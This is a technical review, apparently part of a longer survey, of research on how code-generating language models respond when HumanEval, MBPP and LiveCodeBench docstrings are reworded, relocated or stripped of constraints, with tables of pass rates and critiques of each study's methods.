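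### Java, C++ and JavaScript

Wang and colleagues worked only in Python and used HumanEval's few tests per problem, which some wrong programs passed. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* applies ReCode's changes to Java, C++ and JavaScript versions of the same 164 problems. Rabbi, Ding and Yang translated EvalPlus, a much larger set of tests, into all three languages, raising the average from about seven tests per problem to more than 700. The new tests also exposed errors in the reference solutions, and the researchers had to correct 30 to 50 of them in each language.

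They tested four models that ReCode had covered and two newer ones, Magicoder-7B from 2023 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 2024. The table compares the two newer models with one of the older ones. Each cell gives the figures for Java, C++ and JavaScript, in that order.

| Model | Original pass@1 | Drop if all 5 versions must pass | The same, past tense only | Drop if 3 of 5 must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
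| CodeGen-6B-multi | 15 / 13 / 14% | 66 / 50 / 63% | 72 / 48 / 57% | 25 / 16 / 33% |
| Magicoder-7B | 63 / 55 / 51% | 33 / 32 / 41% | 19 / 21 / 27% | 11 / 11 / 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55 / 57 / 60% | 52 / 34 / 42% | 41 / 25 / 37% | 14 / 7 / 12% |

The stricter tests lowered the original scores slightly but hardly affected the drops. With HumanEval's own tests, Magicoder's drops were 30%, 29% and 37%, three or four points below those in the table.

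When docstrings were changed, Qwen2.5-Coder lost 52% in Java and 34% in C++, while Magicoder lost almost the same in both. These two newer models don't fit the paper's overall finding that Java is the most resilient language and C++ the most fragile. A team that works in one language would learn more from a test in that language than from a general ranking.

Magicoder's 33% should be compared with the 24% average from 2022, and by that standard the newer models look worse. Comparing it with the 58% for CodeGen-16B-mono would suggest that models had become far more robust, but the two figures were calculated differently. For the 58%, ReCode counted a problem as passed only if the model solved it under all ten types of change, whereas the totals from Rabbi and colleagues appear to be averages over the ten types. Magicoder passed 42% of Java problems in total but only 36% under synonym substitution,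 which would be impossible if the total required success on every type.

Sampling noise probably explains much of the difference. Rabbi and colleagues call their scoring greedy in one place, but elsewhere they give a temperature of 0.2 and note that identical prompts still produced varied outputs. The change to past tense offers a rough check because it has no random element, so all five prompts for a problem should be the same. In ReCode, it reduced CodeGen-6B-multi's performance by only 3% in Python, but here it reduced the same model's performance by 48% to 72%. The programming language could account for part of this gap, as could sampling noise, which has a larger effect when all five outputs must pass. Running the original docstrings five times would have shown how much was due to noise.

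Models within the same study can still be compared despite these difficulties, because the same noise affected all of them. Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder lost a smaller share of their solved problems than CodeGen-6B-multi in all three languages. When a problem needed only three passes out of five, which makes the count much less sensitive to noise, the newer models lost 6% to 14% and the older one lost 16% to 33%. So sensitivity to wording fell between 2022 and 2024, at least among small open models, but didn't disappear.

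Stronger models solve nearly all of HumanEval, so the average effect of rewording on their scores has to be small. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3% on Akli and colleagues' vaguer descriptions, so the vagueness lowered its score by at most 3.7 percentage points. This result doesn't show how strong models would do on harder tasks, where the loss could be larger.

### Repairing a damaged docstring

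If typos cause failures, one remedy is to correct them before the model writes any code. Rabbi and colleagues gave Magicoder each altered docstring and told it to fix the grammar, spelling and typos without deleting information or adding code. They then put the corrected text back into the prompt and asked Magicoder to write the program.

| Language | Newly passing after repair | Newly failing after repair | Net gain |
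|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 6.4% | 4.3% | 2.1 points |
| Java | 7.4% | 5.8% | 1.6 points |
| JavaScript | 11.7% | 4.6% | 7.1 points |

These averages cover all ten types of change. Repair helped most with surface damage such as misplaced spaces. It helped little with synonyms and back-translation, and sometimes made them worse. Rabbi and colleagues point out that a back-translated docstring is already good English, so an instruction to fix the grammar gives the model nothing to correct. The model may then rewrite a sound sentence and move it further from the original meaning.

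The net gains in C++ and Java are small enough to need a control. At a temperature above zero, rerunning the model on the damaged docstring would turn some failures into passes and some passes into failures. The study has no such rerun, so it can't show how many of the new passes are due to the repair. JavaScript's seven-point gain is harder to attribute to chance, because if the underlying success rate were unchanged, there should be roughly as many new failures as new passes.

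When repair works, it suggests that the model originally failed because it had to interpret the damaged text and write the program at once. The same model can do these steps separately, first turning the text back into ordinary English and then writing the correct program from it, so it had the knowledge for both.

### Training the sensitivity away

Another remedy is to train on damaged prompts. In *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with three sizes of CodeGen. They used the changes from ReCode, which several of them had also worked on, to alter copies of real programs, with at most two kinds of change per program.

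If such copies were simply added to the training data, the model would learn to produce typos as well as tolerate them, because a language model learns to predict every token it sees. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded the artificial typos from the training loss, so the model still saw them as context but wasn't trained to predict them. They also added a loss term that penalises the model if its next-token predictions differ between the original and altered copies where the text is the same. If a docstring says "evenly" in one copy and "evnely" in the other, the model should predict the same code after both. A related term temporarily hides some variable and function names from the model so that it depends on them less.

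To judge the result they used HumanEval and MBPP together, with ten versions of each change instead of ReCode's usual five. These are the docstring results for the 6-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Original pass@1 | Worst-case pass rate | Worst-case drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.0% | 12.8% | 64% |
| More ordinary code | 40.1% | 20.2% | 50% |
| Some programs replaced by altered copies | 37.6% | 20.5% | 45% |
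| The full CodeFort method | 37.9% | 23.1% | 39% |

Ordinary training on code the model had not seen before (second row) raised the worst-case pass rate by about seven points, and CodeFort's special methods (fourth row) added about three more. Without the second row, the whole gain of about ten points would appear to come from robustness training. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, gained more from the special methods than from ordinary training. Its worst-case pass rate rose from 3.6% to 6.2% with ordinary training and to 9.7% with CodeFort.

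Training can reduce the sensitivity, but the 6-billion-parameter model still lost 39% of its solved problems in the worst case. It also solved slightly fewer original problems than the model trained on ordinary code alone. Because Zhang and colleagues drew the training and test changes from the same list, the gains may not carry over to kinds of rewording not on the list. Testing on a held-out change, for example by training without back-translation and then testing with it, would better predict performance in ordinary use.

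### Why stability is not evidence of reading

When a model writes a correct program from the original docstring but an incorrect one from a reworded version, its handling of the description is unstable. This is a fault, because the meaning hasn't changed, but it also shows that the prose affected the output. If CodeGen had written `truncate_number` from the name and the example alone, typos in the prose should have made no difference.

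Stability is even harder to interpret, because a model that relies on the function's name or on memory is stable too. ReCode's docstring tests leave the name unchanged, so separating these explanations requires changing the name and the wording, separately and then together.

The same doubt applies to improvements. Newer models may hold steady because they understand varied English better, or because they have seen more solutions to HumanEval. CodeFort's comparison term doesn't penalize a model for ignoring docstrings, since such a model would make identical predictions after "evenly" and "evnely". Only the rest of the training gives the model a reason to use the description. The altered copies all describe the same program as the original, so the comparison doesn't teach the model to tell a harmless typo from a change in meaning, such as "more than" becoming "at least".

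## Moving the specification to another place in the prompt

A relocation test keeps the wording of a description but changes its position in the prompt or how it is marked in the file. A model that reads its specification should write the same function either way, as a programmer would. There is much less evidence on relocation than on rewording, and most of it dates from 2022 or comes from experiments that changed something else at the same time.

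### The possible moves

The moves start from a docstring in its usual place:

```python
def count_long_words(text: str, limit: int) -> int:
    """Return how many words in text have more than limit characters."""
```

The smallest change turns the docstring into a comment and leaves it where it was:

```python
def count_long_words(text: str, limit: int) -> int:
    # Return how many words in text have more than limit characters.
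```

The comment can also go above the signature:

```python
# Return how many words in text have more than limit characters.
def count_long_words(text: str, limit: int) -> int:
```

In some other languages, the specification usually goes above the function. The JavaScript prompts in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, for example, have the description and examples in a block comment there. Differences between those results and ReCode's Python results could therefore come from the language, the position of the specification, or both.

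The description can also go in the user's chat message instead of the file. The user asks for a function that returns how many words have more than `limit` characters, and the file contains only the signature.

If the prompt already contains some code, comments can stand together at the top or next to the lines they describe. Here they are together:

```python
def count_long_words(text: str, limit: int) -> int:
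    # Split text on whitespace.
    # Count the words that have more than limit characters.
    words = text.split()
```

And here they are spread out, so that the requirement comes immediately before the line the model has to write:

```python
def count_long_words(text: str, limit: int) -> int:
    # Split text on whitespace.
    words = text.split()
    # Count the words that have more than limit characters.
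```

### ReCode's conversion to comments

Wang and colleagues tested the smallest of these changes in 2022. Their software put `#` in front of every docstring line, including the examples, and left the text below the signature. The conversion is deterministic, so each problem has one altered version and the worst-case drop is the relative fall in pass@1. A separate test, which added a blank line between the docstring and the code, shows the effect of a trivial layout change.

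The table gives the drops for all nine models. Unlike the "mono" versions of CodeGen, the "multi" versions had no extra training on Python.

| Model | Original pass@1, HumanEval | Comments, HumanEval | Blank line, HumanEval | Comments, MBPP | Blank line, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 0.402 | 16.7% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| CodeGen-2B-multi | 0.293 | 2.1% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 4.0% |
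| CodeGen-6B-mono | 0.518 | 16.5% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 0.366 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 0.549 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |
| CodeGen-16B-multi | 0.390 | 14.1% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| InCoder-1B | 0.189 | 22.6% | 3.2% | 22.5% | 17.8% |
| InCoder-6B | 0.323 | 9.4% | 3.8% | 9.5% | 16.9% |
| GPT-J | 0.250 | 22.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 12.9% |

CodeGen-16B-mono's score on HumanEval fell from 0.549 to 0.457, or from 90 solved problems to 75. Based on its Robust Relative score, 18 problems newly failed and three newly passed (p ≈ 0.0015, McNemar's test). The blank line left its score unchanged, with one problem lost and one gained. By the same test, the effect of comments is significant at the 0.05 level for seven of the nine models, and three of those results remain significant after a Holm correction.

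CodeGen-2B-multi shows a drop of only 2.1%, a net loss of one problem, but nine of its results changed. It failed five problems it had previously solved and solved four it had previously failed.

The MBPP results are harder to interpret. Adding a blank line lowered the performance of InCoder-6B and GPT-J more than converting the docstring to comments did, even though the blank line left the docstring intact. These models were sensitive to layout in general, so their drops are weak evidence of whether they used a description less when it was in a comment.

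### Half of the solution was already in the prompt

ReCode's format tests have a more serious flaw as a check on whether a model reads its specification, because each prompt includes the first half of the reference solution's lines, rounded down. Wang and colleagues added these lines to imitate a programmer who has already written part of a function. The added code raised CodeGen-16B-mono's score from 0.305 to 0.549 before any change of format.

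One MBPP problem, `remove_Occ`, requires a function that removes the first and last occurrences of a character from a string. The prompt already contains a loop that finds and deletes the first occurrence. A model could predict from the examples that the remaining code is a similar loop starting at the other end, and it would then pass wherever the description appeared in the prompt.

A small drop may therefore mean only that the model didn't need the description. A large drop is also ambiguous, because the conversion puts the description directly above the first line of code, where programmers usually put comments about that line. The model may have mistaken a specification of the whole function for a note on the code below it. Running the same conversion on prompts without partial code would remove both doubts.

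*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) extended ReCode's tests to Llama 3 and CodeLlama. The models were generally most robust to sentence-level changes and less robust to word-level changes, but this doesn't show whether the description's position matters. Also, 38% of the prompts contained partial code, and neither model is recent.

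### What else changes when a description moves

Every move also changes something besides position, and each of these side effects needs its own control.

| Side effect | Control |
|---|---|
| Different tokens, such as a `#` on every line | Convert the docstring to comments without moving it |
| Different indentation above and below the signature | Keep the comment below the signature and remove its indentation, which Python allows |
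| A longer or shorter distance to the code the model writes | Add irrelevant text between the description and that code |
| Less resemblance to the training data | Put an irrelevant comment in the new place and leave the docstring where it was |
| Examples that move along with the prose | Leave the examples out, or keep them in one place throughout |
| A different form of answer when the request comes by chat | Use the same outer request in every condition, and read the failed answers |

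The effect of resemblance to the training data is the hardest to separate from the others. Python code often has a docstring just below the signature and less often has a full specification in comments above it. If an irrelevant comment above the signature lowers the score as much as moving the description there, the unfamiliar layout probably caused the drop. With an open model, the tester can also compare the probability the model assigns to the function's signature under each layout.

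### Placement studies from 2025 and 2026

No published study seems to have moved an unchanged description between these places in a 2026 model's prompt and scored the resulting programs. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025) similarly noted that earlier research on long prompts had not examined how position affects a model's understanding of what code does.

The closest experiment uses fill-in-the-middle prompts, which give a model the code before and after a gap and ask for the missing part. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, made 312 such tasks from HumanEval by removing the docstrings and one line of each solution. GPT-4.1 wrote an instruction for each missing line, and the researchers revised the unrealistic ones. They then trained a separate copy of each model for each position of the instruction. These are the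 copies' pass@1 scores with and without the instruction:

| Position of the instruction | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, with / without | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Before all the code | 92.6 / 77.9% | 78.2 / 60.3% |
| Between the code before and after the gap | 93.6 / 76.6% | 95.2 / 76.3% |
| After all the code | 92.3 / 78.2% | 95.8 / 76.3% |

The instruction's position hardly mattered for DeepSeek-Coder. The copy of Qwen2.5-Coder trained with the instruction first scored 17 points lower than the copies trained with it elsewhere, and Sun and colleagues advise against putting it there. But that copy also scored 16 points lower than the others when none of them had an instruction. Adding the instruction raised its score by 18 points and theirs by 19 or 20, so it used the instruction about as well as they did. Training with the instruction first seems to have damaged the model's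 general ability to fill gaps in code.

Giving the instruction its own marked section made a bigger difference. Sun and colleagues trained further copies with the instruction as an ordinary comment at the end of the code before the gap, almost the same place as the marked section in the middle row of the table. The comment versions scored 79.0% for DeepSeek-Coder and 88.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder, against 93.6% and 95.2% with the marked section. Separate training limits this comparison as well, because the comment versions scored lower than the original models did with the same comments (84.6% and 91.0%).

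Moving a request from the file to a chat message can cause failures unrelated to whether the model read the request. With a chat-style request, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 21.8% on Sun and colleagues' tasks, 69 points below the base model. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested both versions in the same fill-in-the-middle format on a similar set of HumanEval gaps, and the instruction-tuned version scored only nine points lower (61.9% against 71.0%). The two sets of tasks differ, but the format probably explains much of the 69-point difference. Sun and colleagues note that chat models tend to repeat the code after the gap or add unrelated code, which fails the tests even if the model interpreted the request correctly.

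Chang and colleagues also tested functions with a docstring and no body, using the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of realistic library use. The instruction-tuned version did better, with 46.5% against 39.7%. Both models were tested on the same format, so this result doesn't measure the effect of relocation, which requires testing one model on two formats. BigCodeBench would suit such a test because it has both a completion version and an instruction version, though a tester would first have to check that both state the same requirements.

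Two other studies varied the position of text that the model itself writes. Pan and colleagues cite *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) for work on placement during decoding, when a model produces its answer. Jiang and colleagues left the specification in place and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to stop at any point in its code and write a block of reasoning, which their software deleted before running the program.

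| Version | Pass@1 on LeetCode problems |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before the code and anywhere inside it | 69.4% |
| Reasoning inside the code only between lines, as in comments | 67.2% |
| No reasoning before the code | 66.6% |
| Reasoning inside the code replaced with padding | 67.6% |

Letting the model reason in the middle of a line added about two points to its score, a small difference for a test with one greedy answer per problem. Most of the benefit remained when padding replaced the reasoning, so the content of the reasoning blocks explains only part of it. When Jiang and colleagues asked the untrained model to reason this way, its score fell from 50.6% to 41.1%.

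Pan and colleagues asked 14 models to write their comments either in a block at the top or among the lines of code. Ten of the models did better with comments among the lines, but the differences went both ways. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33.7% with a block at the top and 45.6% with spread comments, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 70.4% and 60.5%. The two prompts also asked for different content, since the block had to set out a whole strategy in 5 to 15 lines. (Shuffling the lines within a block, which they also tried, changes their order but not their place.)

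Research on general instructions gives no simple rule about position either. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list and whether models followed it. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), compliance with identical instructions ranged from 26% when they were in a tool's description to 65% when the prompt repeated them in several places. Because of the repetition, position alone doesn't explain that range. The content of the instructions also explained four times as much of the variation as their position did.

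Position seems to matter more when instructions conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested contradictory instructions inside realistic text, and models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and thinking mode. In a relocation test, the prompt should therefore contain no second description and no function name that contradicts the docstring.

### A minimal relocation test

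A clean test needs problems that the model can solve from the prose alone. Each prompt should have a neutral function name, no examples and no partial code. Every condition uses the same outer request, such as "Complete this file and return only the finished function".

| Condition | Where the description is | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| A | In a docstring below the signature | The baseline |
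| B | In a `#` comment below the signature | Form, compared with A |
| C | In a `#` comment above the signature | Position, compared with B |
| D | In the user's request, just before the file | Leaving the file, compared with C |
| E | As in A, with an irrelevant comment of the same length above the signature | Unfamiliar layout, compared with A |
| F | Nowhere | Correct guesses |

Conditions A to E each need two versions of the description, one with the original meaning and one with a small edit, such as replacing "more than" with "at least". F adds one more prompt, for a total of 11 per problem. Generating five answers to each prompt produces 55 programs per problem, or 5,500 for a set of 100 problems. The tester runs every program against the tests for both meanings and compares conditions problem by problem. If C scores lower than B, a follow-up run of B without indentation shows whether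 the indentation was responsible.

The edited versions separate two kinds of failure. Suppose a model gets these invented results:

| Condition | "More than" | "At least" |
|---|---|---|
| A: docstring | 95% | 90% |
| C: comment above the signature | 95% | 60% |

If the new layout had made the model worse at coding in general, both columns should have fallen. A fall in only the second column suggests that the model relied less on the description and wrote the more obvious program. Running the failed programs against the tests for the original meaning can confirm this, because the programs should pass.

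A prompt that tests comments spread among lines of code must include some code, which could bring back ReCode's problem. The tester can avoid this by including only code that is correct under both meanings. The line `words = text.split()` meets this condition, but any line containing `>` would reveal the answer.

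## Removing and completing parts of the specification

Testers can also delete information from a prompt, or add more. If a model's score falls when they delete a fact from the docstring, the model was probably using that fact. If the score stays the same, the model may have found the fact elsewhere in the prompt, guessed it or remembered the solution. The tests may also never have checked it.

### Why one deletion can look harmless

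In this version of the invented prompt, the docstring no longer gives the rule for which words count as long:

```python
def count_long_words(text: str, limit: int) -> int:
    """Return how many words in text are long.
    >>> count_long_words("a small red boat", 3)
    2
    """
```

A careful reader can still infer the deleted rule from the example. With a limit of 3 the answer is 2, so "small" and "boat" count and "red" doesn't. If the tester also deletes the example, the names still make "more than `limit`" easy to guess. A model could therefore pass after either deletion whether or not it had used the original sentence.

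Deleting two sources of information separately and then together gives a better picture. If deleting more text never helps the model, the losses are related like this:

joint loss − (first loss + second loss) = S − D

S is the number of problems the model starts failing only when both sources are removed, because either one was enough. D is the number it starts failing when either source is removed alone, because it needed both. A positive result means the two sources were mostly substitutes for each other. A tester who deletes the sources only one at a time will miss every problem counted in S and underestimate how much the model depends on the information the two sources share.

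### Names, keywords and examples

Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, tested both kinds of deletion on models released by 2022. They generated three examples for each MBPP problem, then split each HumanEval and MBPP prompt into a name, a description and examples. They then renamed the function to `func`, deleted keywords from the description or deleted the examples. They also changed the function's name in the examples, which would otherwise have revealed the original name.

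A filter was meant to ensure that a reader could recover every deleted keyword. A small language model proposed keywords, and the software kept those related to programming. It then deleted a keyword only if the prompt still contained a similar word, an earlier use of the same word or, for a type such as "list", a value of that type. In a task to reverse a list and return its second item, the software could delete only "list". It rejected "second" as too unlike programming words and found nothing else in the prompt to match "reverse" or "return".

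The table gives pass@1 for Codex v2, the strongest model in the study, averaged over ten runs.

| Removed | HumanEval | Loss | MBPP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.4% | | 60.1% | |
| Name | 44.5% | 4.9 | 57.9% | 2.2 |
| Keywords | 37.1% | 12.3 | 52.1% | 8.0 |
| Examples | 41.4% | 8.0 | 48.8% | 11.3 |
| Name and keywords | 24.2% | 25.2 | 47.2% | 12.9 |
| Name and examples | 34.1% | 15.3 | 42.6% | 17.5 |

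On HumanEval, Codex's separate losses from removing the function name and removing the keywords add up to 17.2 points, but removing both together lowered its score by 25.2. For many problems, then, Codex could use either one to make up for the loss of the other. A tester who only renamed functions would have measured a loss of 4.9 points, but removing the name lowered the score by 12.9 points once the keywords were gone.

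Weaker models didn't always show this pattern. CodeGen-Mono 6B lost 7.9 points without the name and 12.2 without the keywords, but only 14.6 without both. It seems to have needed both on many problems, so the second deletion often affected problems that the model already failed after the first.

The filter compares individual words, so it doesn't test whether a reader could recover the requirement. Mouselinos and colleagues checked it by using Codex v2 to measure how plausible the altered prompts were, which tests natural wording more than content. Deleting a single keyword lowered Codex's HumanEval score to 36.0%, slightly below its score with all the keywords deleted. The loss therefore didn't grow with the amount of missing information, and broken sentences may have caused part of it. Deleting the same number of unimportant words would have shown how much of the loss came from broken sentences.

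In at least four of the paper's illustrative pairs, the program presented as correct fails an example in its own prompt. One task asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold, but the "correct" program compares only neighbours, as does the "incorrect" one. Another asks whether a number is the sum of four positive even numbers. The "correct" program wrongly accepts 4, while the "incorrect" one has sound logic apart from a misspelled `return`. These errors don't invalidate the scores, which come from unit tests, but they make the pairs poor evidence of how the models reasoned.

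The researchers also tried to reduce the weakness by training three sizes of CodeParrot, a small open model, on MBPP problems with and without the deletions, then testing them on HumanEval. Training on the unaltered problems made almost no difference. Training on the altered ones raised the largest model's pass@100 on renamed functions from 12.5% to 13.8%, recovering about a quarter of the drop caused by renaming. Its pass@1 rose only from 3.8% to 3.9%.

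A small version of Bloom, a general language model, gained more when its training also included contest problems with long descriptions. Its pass@1 on renamed functions rose from 2.5% to 3.6%, which is close to its score on the original prompts. This suggests that a model can learn to get more from the description when the name is missing. But the gain is about two HumanEval problems, and the training and the test used the same kinds of deletion.

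### The whole docstring

Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools*, deleted entire HumanEval docstrings, including the examples. In a separate test they kept the docstrings and renamed every function `foo`. The table gives the share of problems that three commercial tools solved in early 2023.

| Tool | Original | No docstring | Named `foo` |
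|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 46.3% | 20.1% | 42.1% |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 31.1% | 14.6% | 27.4% |
| ChatGPT | 65.2% | 22.0% | 61.6% |

ChatGPT lost two-thirds of its correct solutions without the docstring, so it was clearly using the text. It still solved 36 problems from the signature alone, by inference or from memory. Tests of whether a model reads HumanEval docstrings should first exclude the problems it can solve without them.

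The problems that models failed without the docstring often had uninformative function names. For example, `will_it_fly(q, w)` has to check that the list `q` is a palindrome and that its sum is at most `w`. Without the docstring, CodeWhisperer wrote a function that returned "YES" or "NO".

Yetiştiren and colleagues also report that deleting the docstring did not lower Copilot's score on 45.1% of problems. This is weak evidence that Copilot doesn't depend on the docstring, because it had already failed every test on 30.5% of the problems, so its score on those could not fall.

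After renaming, each tool solved only six or seven fewer problems. With one answer per problem, a change that small could be noise for any single tool, though all three did worse. The tools also still had the full docstring to make up for the changed name, so the result doesn't show that names are unimportant when a docstring is thin.

When `decimal_to_binary` was renamed `foo`, CodeWhisperer returned a line that counts the characters of its input found in "2357BCDE". That resembles a solution to the preceding HumanEval problem, which counts prime digits in a hexadecimal number. CodeWhisperer could read local files, so it may have drawn on that problem, whose function had also been renamed `foo`. Running each prompt in an empty workspace would rule this out.

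### One missing constraint

Akli and colleagues applied the removal test to newer models and richer prompts. They ran ten models, from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on HumanEval and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The table gives the average change in pass@1.

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One explicit constraint removed | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
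| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Typos and broken formatting | −1 point | −0.4 points |

(For formatting on HumanEval, the paper's text gives 1.5 points, but the ten models' scores average just over 1.)

They attribute the gap between the benchmarks to redundancy, since a fact missing from one part of a LiveCodeBench prompt often appears in another. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of "distinct positive integers" in which no two elements add up to k. The edited version omits "distinct positive", but a sample still gives 3 as the answer for two elements. If the elements could be equal, the sum could be 1 + 1 = 2, so a reader can infer from the sample that they must be different.

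But the comparison in points exaggerates the effect, because most of the models solve few LiveCodeBench problems and their scores can't fall far. Removing a constraint lowered the average score by 16% of its original value on HumanEval and by about 4% on LiveCodeBench. For GPT-5-mini, the best model on LiveCodeBench, the two losses were nearly equal, at 10% and 8%, so rich prompts protected it much less than the average suggests. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 52.5% to 48.5%, as it failed 105 problems it had solved before and solved 65 it had failed (p ≈ 0.003, McNemar's test).

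Akli and colleagues also measured attention, the weights a model gives earlier tokens when it processes a new one. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the attention went to the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% went to the input format and samples, which stayed in the altered prompts. This fits the redundancy explanation, but they looked only at the last layer and the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Longer parts of a prompt also tend to get more attention because they contain more tokens, and high attention to a part doesn't prove that it changed the program. Deleting the samples along with the constraint would be a more direct test. If the samples were making up for the missing constraint, the LiveCodeBench loss should grow sharply.

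### New words and new names

The vaguer prompts replaced precise words with broader ones and also gave functions and inputs less informative names, so `intersperse(numbers, delimeter)` became `place_between(items, filler)`. To separate the effects of these two changes on HumanEval, Akli and colleagues also ran a version with the new wording and the original function names.

| Model | Original prompt | New wording, old name | New wording, new names |
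|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7% | 96.3% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.3% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.6% | 69.5% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0% | 73.2% | 68.3% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.9% | 54.9% | 54.3% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.2% | 41.5% | 45.1% |

Over all ten models, the wording accounted for a loss of 3.9 points and the names for another 3.2. The paper's breakdown for DeepSeek-Coder-33B doesn't match its scores. The breakdown lists a loss of 3.7 points from wording and a gain of 1.2 from names, but the scores give a gain of 1.2 from wording and a loss of 4.9 from names.

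They suggest that small models in particular use function names to recall solutions. The scores only partly fit this explanation, since Claude lost 7.3 points with the new names, more than any model except DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. *When Names Disappear* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea that names help models recall answers. It found that hiding names in existing code generally made models worse at predicting the code's output, even though the names don't affect what the code does.

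But names also carry information. When the docstring is vague, `intersperse` may be the clearest remaining clue that the new element goes between the others. The study can't show whether Claude relies on the name even when the docstring is precise, or only when it is vague, because it has no fourth version with the original wording and new names.

The harness may also have caused some of the losses by calling renamed functions by their old names. If it had done so for every prompt, almost every program would have failed. Claude scored 89.0%, so the fault can't have affected every prompt, but it may have affected some. Compared with the original prompts, GPT-5-mini had ten more programs that failed to run and twelve fewer that passed, so run-time errors could account for most of its loss.

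The execution rates are doubtful. On LiveCodeBench, the reported share of programs that ran is exactly 0.1 points above pass@1 in all 40 combinations of model and prompt version. That would mean almost every wrong answer came from a program that didn't run, which is implausible.

### Cases where vaguer text helped

The small average changes on LiveCodeBench hide many individual flips. The table gives the average number per model.

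| Change | HumanEval, broken / fixed | LiveCodeBench, broken / fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint removed | 24.0 / 4.7 | 38.7 / 29.4 |
| Vaguer words and names | 19.5 / 7.9 | 43.0 / 41.1 |

(The paper's flip table names GPT-4o-mini where its score table has GPT-5-mini. The flips match GPT-5-mini's scores, so this looks like a labelling error.)

Akli and colleagues summarise these flips with the ratio of fixed to broken problems. Removing constraints gives a ratio of 0.20 on HumanEval and 0.89 on LiveCodeBench, and making the wording vaguer gives 0.40 and 0.99. The 0.89 is an average of ten ratios, raised by StarCoder2's ratio of 2.00. Dividing all the fixed problems by all the broken ones gives 0.76, so removing a constraint broke more problems than it fixed on LiveCodeBench too.

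They conclude that precise wording sometimes misleads models, and offer some plausible cases. One problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path through the network. Given the original prompt, Claude subtracted the longest single road instead. When the prompt no longer said that roads could be up to 10⁹ long, Claude wrote the correct program. In another problem, when "currency" became "resource", the program correctly worked forwards through the exchanges instead of backwards.

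The researchers sorted such cases by cause. They attributed 39% of Claude's 54 gains from missing constraints to constraint lines that had made it misread the input format, and 35% to constraints that had suggested the wrong algorithm. For vaguer wording, they studied Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's 52 gains and most often credited new variable names or more general terms. They arrived at these explanations after seeing the results, and the paper presents them as hypotheses.

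A simpler explanation for many of the gains is that a model may be so close to the limit of its ability on a problem that almost any change to the prompt can tip the result either way. As a rough check, subtracting the flips for the other two changes from the paper's overall total leaves about 34 broken and 30 fixed problems per model for typos and broken formatting. These changes fixed about as many problems as removing a constraint did, even though they don't remove a misleading requirement.

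Akli and colleagues put more weight on problems that improved in at least two of the ten models. There were 69 of these with vaguer wording and 27 with missing constraints. If each model's gains had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, the counts would have been about 58 and 31. They then narrow the list to 47 problems that no model newly failed. More gains than losses is to be expected on these problems, because they were selected for their gains.

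Some of the individual explanations may still be right. To test the road example, a researcher could collect 20 answers with the line about road lengths and 20 without it, then replace the line with a harmless one and collect more answers. If the line suggests the wrong algorithm, the error should be consistently more common when the line is present.

### How GPT-5-mini passed without the constraint

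GPT-5-mini still solved 86.6% of HumanEval with a constraint missing. It failed only 17 of the 158 problems it had solved originally. A model can pass such a problem in several ways, each of which needs a different check, so these results alone don't show that GPT-5-mini ignores docstrings.

| Why the program can still pass | How to check |
|---|---|
| The name or the examples imply the constraint | Use a neutral name and delete those examples |
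| The tests never check the constraint | Run a program that breaks only that constraint and see whether it fails |
| The constraint is the obvious choice anyway | Ask for a less obvious one, such as "at least" instead of "more than" |
| The model remembers the solution | Repeat the test on problems it can't have seen |

The first explanation applies to some problems. The edited docstring for `intersperse` only describes inserting a number "into the input list", but the prompt still includes the function's name and an example in which [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 4, 2, 4, 3]. GPT-5-mini also wrote the edited prompts, so it may have tended to delete constraints it could easily fill in.

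In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on incomplete or vague versions of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original pass@1 | Information missing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, with extra tests | 92.9% | 87.9% | 5.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench, 182 recent problems | 30.8% | 28.5% | 2.3 points |
| MBPP, with extra tests | 79.7% | 39.1% | 40.6 points |

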